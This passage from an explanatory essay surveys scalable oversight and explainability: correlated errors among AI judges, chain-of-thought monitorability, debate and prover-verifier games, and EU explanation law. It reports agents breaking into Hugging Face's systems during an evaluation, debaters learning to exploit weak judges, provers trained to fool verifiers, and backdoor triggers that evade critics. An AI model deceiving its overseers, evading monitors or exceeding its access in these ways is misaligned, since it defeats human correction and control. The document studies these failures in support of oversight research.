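Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement, calculated from the probability each model gives to each option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected if the models' mistakes were unrelated. A $\kappa_p$ of zero means that the models agree no more than expected. Suppose two models each get 80% of a set of four-option questions right. With unrelated mistakes, they would both be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong option about 1.3% of the time, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is about 0.653. If they agree on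 80% of the questions, $\kappa_p$ is about 0.42.

Goel's team then had nine models judge 39 models' written answers to difficult exam questions, without access to the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, where the researchers knew the correct answers, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

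Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They find this especially worrying because people are likely to rely more on AI checkers as mistakes get harder for them to find.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found much the same in two large collections of answers. In the first, with 71 models, two models that both got a four-option question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. In the second, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Using a checker from a different company would help only slightly, because models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about two percentage points more often than other pairs in the first collection and seven in the second.

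Kim's team also describes how a model misjudges other models when its own answers serve as the answer key. It overrates weaker models because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given too, and it underrates stronger models because it marks their correct answers wrong whenever its own answers are wrong. This is a problem for using a weaker model to check a stronger one, because a checker that compares an explanation with its own beliefs will tend to reject the parts that go beyond them.

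Asking many models doesn't necessarily help. If 15 checkers made unrelated mistakes and each was right 75% of the time, a majority vote between two options would be right about 98% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) had 15 models vote on legal questions. The vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

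Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors that GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model made on 568 forecasting questions had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Some of the mistakes that models seem to share may be errors in the answer key. If the official answer to an exam question is wrong, two models that both answer correctly will seem to share a mistake. Such cases make up a larger share of the best models' apparent errors, so they may explain part of the trend towards more similar mistakes. Goel's measurements also come from multiple-choice questions, and models that choose the same wrong option might write different explanations for it.

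Some checkers avoid the problem because they don't rely on a language model's judgment. A proof assistant rejects an invalid step even if many models rate it as valid. Running a program on new inputs can reveal a mistake that every model failed to detect in the code. But most explanations of a diagnosis, a loan decision or a company's strategy have no formal version to check.

### Labels for the parts of a network

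Language models already help explain other networks, and here researchers can measure how well they do. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 label each of the 307,200 units they studied in GPT-2 XL, a much older model. GPT-4 read passages on which a unit was strongly active and wrote a short description of what the unit responded to. It then used only this description to predict the unit's activations on other text. The score measured how closely the predictions matched the real activations, with a maximum of 1.

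Just over 1,000 descriptions, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and most scored poorly. Some may have scored poorly because their units respond to several unrelated things, which no short description can capture well.

Newer systems test and revise their labels. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a language-model agent that labels features, which are simpler patterns that another tool extracts from a network's activations. To test each label, the agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It runs them through the network, scores the label on seven measures and looks for a better label.

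The first label for one feature described expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting, but after testing, the agent found that the feature responded mainly to informal French. For another feature, labels about computer code and about medical research did almost equally well, so the agent reported that the feature probably had more than one meaning.

The main result is that a revised label beat the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These win rates don't measure what share of the labels are correct. They also overstate the improvement, because each original is compared with up to four revised labels. If all five labels were equally good and their scores varied at random, a revised label would come first 80% of the time. The French example is better evidence that testing helps, since anyone can compare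 the label with the texts that activate the feature.

Automated labelling also makes people depend on a model to choose which features they examine. When the agent searches for features related to a topic, a language model screens the candidates and keeps between 0.2% and 4%. People can examine the features it keeps, but they are unlikely to check the thousands it rejects. If the screening model and the network under study have similar blind spots, the screening model could reject the most important feature.

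### Reasoning that stops being readable

People can currently learn something about what a model is doing by reading its chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) examines this. Monitorability is the extent to which a person or program can detect, from a model's chain of thought, how the model is behaving or what it is about to do.

The paper gives two reasons why reading a model's written reasoning can work. On difficult tasks, current models have to write out intermediate steps because they can't otherwise carry out such a long chain of computation, so the text contains at least some of the reasoning that leads to their actions. On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning even though they don't need to. Monitors can rely more on the first reason, which applies to many of the tasks where a model could do serious harm.

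Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity to monitor chains of thought fragile because ordinary changes in training could remove it. Most chains of thought are readable because models first learn from human writing. Further training that rewards only correct results does not reward readability, and the traces of one maze-solving network became less valid under such training. Training that rewards chains of thought for looking good could make them less informative about what the model does. Developers could also build models that reason in latent states instead of words. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure monitorability and consider it when deciding whether to train or release a model.

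In September 2026, OpenAI stated that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model. The decline Korbak's group warned about is therefore no longer just hypothetical. But this is a developer's finding about one model, so it doesn't establish a general trend, and a model can become less monitorable while its chain of thought remains useful.

People outside the company can do little to check such a finding. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users summaries of the reasoning. These summaries could stay just as clear even if the original reasoning became harder to follow. Outside researchers would need the original text and enough information about training to judge what had changed.

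People may still be able to understand a less readable chain of thought, for example by learning its abbreviations or reconstructing the steps it leaves out. But monitoring has to work while the model is running, and an interpretation that takes researchers six months would come too late to stop an action.

### Too much text for anyone to read

Text can be easy to understand but too long for people to read in the time they have. In August 2026, METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, reported on an incident in which agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR counted over 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had exchanged.

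Reading 70,000 items at one minute each would take a person almost 1,170 hours, or 29 working weeks of 40 hours. The reader would also have to remember which messages answered which others and what each agent already knew. Even if every message were clear, the reader could miss a plan whose parts were spread over several conversations, much as the parts of a dangerous theory were spread among the five biologists.

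Reading a random sample works well for common behaviour and badly for rare behaviour. Suppose an investigator reads 1,000 of the 70,000 items. If 1% of the items concern some forbidden activity, the sample will almost certainly include several of them. But if only ten items in the whole collection reveal the activity, the chance of missing all of them is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1{,}000}{70{,}000}\right)^{10} \approx 0.87.$$

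Search tools and language models can reduce the work. An investigator can search for the name of a target, follow an agent's messages in order, or have a model summarise each conversation. These methods are most useful when the investigator already knows what happened and wants to find out how. They are less useful for noticing something unexpected, and a summary may leave out the remark that would have made a person suspicious. If the summarising model resembles the agents, it may also make the same mistakes.

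Still, written records are much better than none. METR could count the messages and study how the agents had worked together because the agents had communicated in readable text. If they had sent the same number of latent messages, investigators would first have faced the huge task of translating them. The volume of text is a bigger obstacle to supervising agents as they work than to investigating them afterwards.

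### Explanations that the law requires

People who can't check an explanation may also be unable to hold anyone responsible for a decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment found that she could not be relied on to pay. She asked Dun & Bradstreet, which had carried out the assessment, how it had reached this result.

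The EU's GDPR gives people in her position a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court ruled that this requires the company to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her personal data. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. One acceptable approach might be to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

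By this standard, the letter in the loan example comes close to what the law requires, because it tells the applicant what she would have scored without the missed payments. The 12 contributions might also be acceptable if the lender presented them clearly, but the 793 numbers from the model with interactions would not be. The Court therefore requires an explanation to suit its recipient, and also to be faithful, since the company must describe what it actually did.

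The applicant can't check the explanation for herself. In the Austrian case, the customer could see that something was wrong only because the information from Dun & Bradstreet suggested that her credit was particularly good, which contradicted the refusal. A false explanation that agreed with the refusal would have been much harder to detect.

The Court's ruling on trade secrets offers a partial remedy. A company that claims the information is secret must give it to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides what she may see. An authority can employ specialists to compare the explanation with the system itself. People who lack the time or skill to check an explanation could therefore rely on these specialists, as long as the specialists can understand the system.

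Publishing a system's code and data is not a substitute for an explanation people can check. Weller describes a Bulgarian law that requires much of the government's software to be open source. He points out that a machine-learning system consists of both algorithms and data, so access to only one may reveal little. Publishing both could expose personal data and make the system easier to manipulate.

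Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a related right when an organisation bases a decision on certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's credit. If the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on someone, that person can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A lender would have to answer even if it bought its model from another company.

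Under the AI Act's original timetable, this right was due to start on 2 August 2026. Amendments in force since July 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so it may formally apply already. But it depends on the high-risk category, and people may find it hard to rely on until the rules for that category apply. The GDPR right in the Austrian case doesn't depend on these dates.

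### Is tested performance enough?

Many people trust things that nobody can fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for over 70 years before researchers discovered in 1971 how it relieves pain, and they still don't fully understand how lithium stabilises mood. They had good reason to use both, because patients who took them got better. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that people should judge medical AI systems the same way, by carefully testing their accuracy, and that demanding explanations could deprive patients of the more accurate systems.

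Weller makes a similar argument about self-driving cars. Society might rely on safety tests, as it does for aircraft autopilots, and accept a car that passes them and very rarely has accidents. He asks whether people would prefer full transparency with many deaths a year or much less transparency with far fewer. On this view, transparency is a means to safety, and developers might save more lives by spending their time on improving the cars instead of explaining them.

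This argument is strong where tests resemble real use and failures are easy to recognise. Testing also avoids several problems with explanations, because a persuasive story can't change how many patients recovered, and counting deaths in a trial doesn't depend on a language model's opinion. The experiments on people's trust strengthen the argument, since an explanation that people can't evaluate may leave them worse off than simply being told how often the system is right.

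But the comparison with medicines has limits. A developer can change a model after testing it or give it new tools, whereas the aspirin sold in a pharmacy is the same substance that was tested in the trial. A model might also behave differently because it is being tested, which a tablet can't do, and models that recite test answers can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. In Weller's example of wolves and huskies, the classifier passed its test because the test pictures had the same snowy backgrounds as the training pictures. An explanation of how it worked could reveal that it relied on the snow before anyone used it on pictures without any.

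Ruling out rare failures also takes many tests. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, a developer needs about 30,000 independent tests without a failure. Testing alone may never provide enough evidence about catastrophic failures that are much rarer than that, so ARC wants to estimate their probability from a network's structure.

Tests also measure how a system performs on average, while people usually ask for an explanation of a single decision. A lender might prove that its model predicts repayment better than any loan officer, but that would not help an applicant if the lender had recorded one of her on-time payments as missed. She would have to learn that missed payments had lowered her score before she could find and dispute the error.

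## Can a weaker reader check a stronger explainer?

If a lender has recorded an on-time payment as missed, the applicant can dispute it without understanding the rest of the model, because she only has to check one fact. Researchers in scalable oversight, the problem of supervising machines more capable than their supervisors, try to make similar checks possible for explanations that nobody can read in full. Their methods direct a person to the few parts worth checking.

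### Random checks and halving

Suppose an argument has 10,000 steps, and a single false step ruins its conclusion. A person who checks 100 steps at random has a 1% chance of finding the false one. She would have to check 9,500 steps to have a 95% chance.

Random checking works much better on arguments that fail only if many steps are wrong. If 100 of the 10,000 steps were false, 100 random checks would find at least one of them about 63% of the time, and 300 checks about 95% of the time.

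A second machine can make the search far shorter. Suppose the argument is a calculation of 10,000 steps, and two machines that start from the same numbers get different final results. The person asks each machine for its result after step 5,000. If the results match, the machines diverged in the second half, and if not, in the first. She then asks about the middle of that half, and keeps halving the range in this way. Since $2^{14} = 16{,}384$, 14 questions are enough to find a single step where both machines start with the same numbers and get different results, and she can check that step herself.

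This works only if she can judge a single step, which is easy for a multiplication but not for a claim that one treatment is safer than another. The machines also must not change their earlier answers, and one of them has to report a correct calculation. If both are wrong, the step she checks may reveal one machine's mistake but not the other's. If they make the same mistake, as similar models often do, they won't disagree about it and she won't know which step to check.

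### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a similar contest for arguments in words. Two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a person then judges which gave the most true and useful information. The systems learn by playing against each other.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer objects that a function returns the wrong value. The first system traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a step that calls a software library. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library is installed, which a person can look up without reading the rest of the code.

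The idea comes from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require. A judge with little time can confirm an answer that comes with a short proof, but many problems have no known short proof. For example, whether White can force a win from some position in a board game may depend on a huge number of continuations. But if one debater chooses White's moves and the other chooses Black's, the judge only has to follow one game. If both play perfectly, White wins that game exactly when White can force a win. Irving and colleagues showed that debate lets a fast judge settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time.

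This result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which the honest debater needs little more computation than it would take to solve the problem, even if its opponent has unlimited power. For a calculation with $T$ steps that uses an amount of memory $S$, the requirements grow as follows:

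| | Grows in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Honest debater's computing time | $T \log T$ |
| Judge's computing time | $S \log T$ |
| Number of human judgements | Constant |

The judge does about as much work as halving would require, with roughly $\log T$ questions and a record of size $S$ to read after each one. The number of human judgements stays constant. If a model drafted a legal contract, a person would have to judge only a small, fixed number of sentences, however long the contract was.

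The drawback is that the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. In the programming example, the author would have to document how and why every piece of code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the version the system itself can judge is short. The pigeonhole proof likewise becomes enormous in a language that can't express how many pigeons there are.

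Two debaters may not always be necessary. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols in which a single machine convinces the judge, including for calculations that rely on human judgement.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Debaters could avoid writing out the whole argument by expanding only the parts they disagree about. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a serious problem with this approach, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. In tests with human debaters and judges, partly on physics questions, they found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

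They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Tests show that it isn't prime, but nobody had found its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater maintains that it is prime, and supports this with two claims (slightly tightened here from the original example):

1. No prime smaller than some number $X$ divides it.
2. No prime between $X$ and its square root divides it.

Together, these claims would prove that the number is prime, so one of them must be false. But the honest debater can't tell which without finding roughly where a factor lies. Halving works when the honest side knows the correct intermediate results, but here the dishonest side has chosen intermediate questions that nobody can answer.

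Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because an honest debater could explain that testing for primes is much easier than finding factors. They were more worried by the physics debates, where the dishonest arguments looked like honest ones. To build such an argument, a debater keeps adding claims that would probably be true if its answer were right, but that each have about a 50% chance of being true if its answer is wrong. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten such claims are all true is about one in 1,000. The debater can then use the false claims to defend its answer without knowing which ones are false.

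The judge sees a long argument that one debater trusts and the other says must contain a mistake somewhere. Almost every step is correct even if the argument is dishonest, so checking a few steps is unlikely to show her which debater is right. Barnes and Christiano concluded that she can trust an argument only if random checks would probably expose a flaw if there were one, either because the argument is short enough or because it would take many flaws to invalidate it. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument to support them.

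The honest physics arguments were also long. Two of them had around 30 parts each with less than half of the argument expanded, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single part to favour the honest side. Experts may have good reasons to be confident in an answer but be unable to justify it to a layperson in small steps, because they rely on concepts and experience the layperson lacks.

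### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) address this problem by changing the opponent's job. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to assign a probability to each of them. The prover must then choose a probability to dispute and indicate whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither system can find a mistake, the estimator wins.

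In the RSA example, the estimator could give each of the two claims a probability of 50%. To win, the prover would have to show that one of these figures is wrong, which requires the knowledge about the factors that the honest debater lacked, so the prover no longer benefits from an argument it doesn't understand.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computation. But an honest prover is guaranteed to win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion. An argument that needs all of 30 claims to be true isn't stable. If the estimator lowers each probability from 100% to 97%, the chance that all 30 are true falls to about 40%, assuming they are independent. So the protocol would reject some correct arguments. A programmer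 could avoid this by supplying many overlapping tests, so that the case for the code didn't depend on any single one.

The guarantee is mathematical, but an early version of the main theorem was wrong because of its definition of stability. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and later became co-authors.

### Experiments with human judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that early experiments with debate had mixed results. Debate helped judges when the debaters could quote from a text that the judges couldn't see. When judges and debaters had the same information, debate was not consistently better than having the judge answer directly.

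Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 non-experts on ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). In one group, each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for a different statement over three turns of at most 100 words. Another group questioned a single adviser, a copy of the same model that argued for one statement whether or not it was true.

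| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question about a related subject | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains in the second, fourth and fifth rows were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues calculated the votes afterwards from individual answers. When groups discussed a debate among themselves, their accuracy hardly changed.

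The headline result is weaker than it looks. Guessing between two options gives 50%, so people who started at 41.3% would have improved by almost nine points if the debate had merely confused them into guessing. Of the 92 people, 38 answered correctly before the debate and 53 after it, and with so few people, a final score of 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. The single-adviser group started above 50%, so guessing would not have raised its score. The votes are better evidence that debates gave people some real information.

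More confident readers were also more often right. Among people who had read debates, including those who later discussed them in groups, 61.3% answered correctly, compared with three quarters of the 27.6% who were at least 85% confident. A supervisor could therefore accept the confident judgements and send the rest for further checking.

### Experiments with weaker models as judges

If models can judge debates, developers can use far more debates than people have time to read. When Carro and colleagues used models as judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of the small Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the other models they tested without assigning a prior belief showed no significant change. These models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges who need help.

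In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) chose problems that the judges often couldn't solve. A stronger model wrote a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The researchers compared this with a setup without a critic and scored the judges by macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

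| Stronger model | Judge | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without testing it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as the researchers acknowledge, but developers could easily test a pair for both conditions before relying on its judge.

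Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. A good critic can point to an input that makes a program give the wrong output, so the judge only has to check that one case.

Weak judges may do better if the advisers cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two adviser models resolved their disagreement step by step instead of arguing against each other. This improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% over debate, while stronger judges did about 3% worse. The comparison covers only one pair of advisers. Cooperation is also risky, because advisers who agree on a wrong answer give the judge no reason to doubt it.

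None of these results shows that a person can judge an explanation that is too large to read. Carro's debates were at most 600 words long, and Elasky's judges saw the complete solution. The tests also used models without further training, whereas in the original proposal the debaters train to win. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wells and others in which such training, with a weaker model as judge, improved mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

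### Training models to write checkable solutions

Developers can also train the explainer to write text that a weaker reader can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with grade-school mathematics problems. They call a solution legible if a reader can follow it well enough to spot any mistake.

OpenAI first trained a model only to get the right answers, according to *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, often solved the same problem several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors in judging these solutions as in judging less optimised ones.

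The researchers then set up a game between a strong model, the prover, and a weak one, the verifier, which had used about a thousandth of the computation in its initial training. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, including those that provers had written in earlier rounds.
2. The prover learned to play two roles. As a helpful prover, it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. As a sneaky prover, it earned rewards for incorrect solutions that did so.

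In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In the third round, a sneaky solution multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. The arithmetic in both multiplications is correct, so a hurried reader could miss the mistake.

To test whether solutions legible to a small model are also legible to people, the researchers recruited 75 checkers, later excluding four who did no better than chance. The checkers had 45 seconds to judge each solution and made almost 16,000 judgements. As the helpful prover's training progressed, they judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they judged its solutions as well as the original model's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems.

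A pilot study also provides some evidence that people found the sneaky solutions harder to judge in later rounds. But its ten participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness or practice could have affected the result.

The method depends on the verifier's size. When the verifier was too small, training became unstable, and when it was as large as the prover, it didn't become harder to fool. Training also requires problems with known answers. For medical or scientific questions that nobody can answer yet, developers would have to hope that a prover trained on easier subjects would still write checkable solutions.

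### Does legibility have to cost accuracy?

Training the helpful prover improved accuracy only about half as much as training for correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60% and the other model's at 80%. A company choosing between these models would have a strong reason to prefer the less legible one.

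Kirchner's team suspected that the loss was partly avoidable, because the same text had to serve as both the model's reasoning and its explanation. They suggested letting one model reason in any style and training another to turn that reasoning into a readable proof. This might also be safer, since training the reasoning directly could teach a model to hide its intentions.

Kim and Lee tested the suggestion. They first trained a model, the solver, only for accuracy. They then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier could check them while keeping the same final answer. On 1,024 new mathematics problems, the results were as follows:

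| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to be both correct and checkable | 22.3% |

The loss of accuracy practically disappeared. Kim and Lee measured legibility only with the verifier and ran no test with people. The models were small and fairly old, and the single model in the last row had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of its low score. So we don't yet know whether a more capable model could avoid the loss of accuracy and still write solutions that people can check.

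The solver was wrong 43% of the time, and a translator that made its wrong answers convincing would do harm. Kim and Lee's training therefore penalised the translator for convincing the verifier of a wrong answer. This again requires someone to know the right answers during training.

### A full version for machines and a summary for people

The solver and translator produce an explanation in two layers, a full version that a machine can use and a shorter or clearer one for people. The loan explanation could have the same form, with the lender giving the broker's agent all 793 numbers and the applicant a letter. The difficulty is checking whether the letter represents the numbers properly.

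Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, which happened 99.8% of the time. This requires much less than reporting what caused the answer. The translator could discard the solver's reasoning and write a different proof of the same answer, as an AI system may do when it writes a mathematical argument in Lean. For a mathematics problem this may not matter, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on who thought of it. But the applicant wants to know why this lender refused her, and a good reason that played no part in the decision wouldn't tell her that.

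A better test is simulatability, which measures how well people who have read only the summary can predict the system's decisions in new cases. No one has to read the full version, and the test would expose a summary that merely sounds convincing.

Yet a summary can do well on this test and leave out the most important fact, because a random sample will probably miss anything rare. Suppose the lender's model refuses one applicant in 10,000 because of a rare combination of features, and the summary correctly describes how the model treats everyone else. A test on 1,000 random applicants has about a 90% chance of including nobody with this combination. For an agent that controls a power grid, the omitted case could be the one in which it causes a blackout.

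Predictions can also be right for the wrong reason. Suppose the summary names income as the main factor, but the model uses the applicant's postcode. If richer and poorer applicants mostly live in different postcodes, the summary will still predict most decisions correctly. But an applicant who finds a better-paid job without moving house will get the same score. Testers could discover this by changing one feature at a time, provided they thought to try the postcode.

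Another machine could use the full explanation to search for cases where the summary fails. People would not have to understand how it found a case in order to check it. They could use the summary to predict what the system will do, then run the system and see whether they were wrong. The machine would then have the kind of task that worked in Elasky's experiments, where the judge could check a specific objection.

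If the critic finds nothing, though, the summary may be complete, or the critic may have missed something. Suppose a model behaves badly only after reading a secret 20-letter phrase. There are about $2 \times 10^{28}$ possible phrases, so a critic that can only try them has practically no chance of finding it. The critic might do better by analysing the model's weights, but if the trigger is well hidden there too, it is in the same position as the honest debater with RSA-2048. It may suspect that the summary omits something but be unable to show the judge what.
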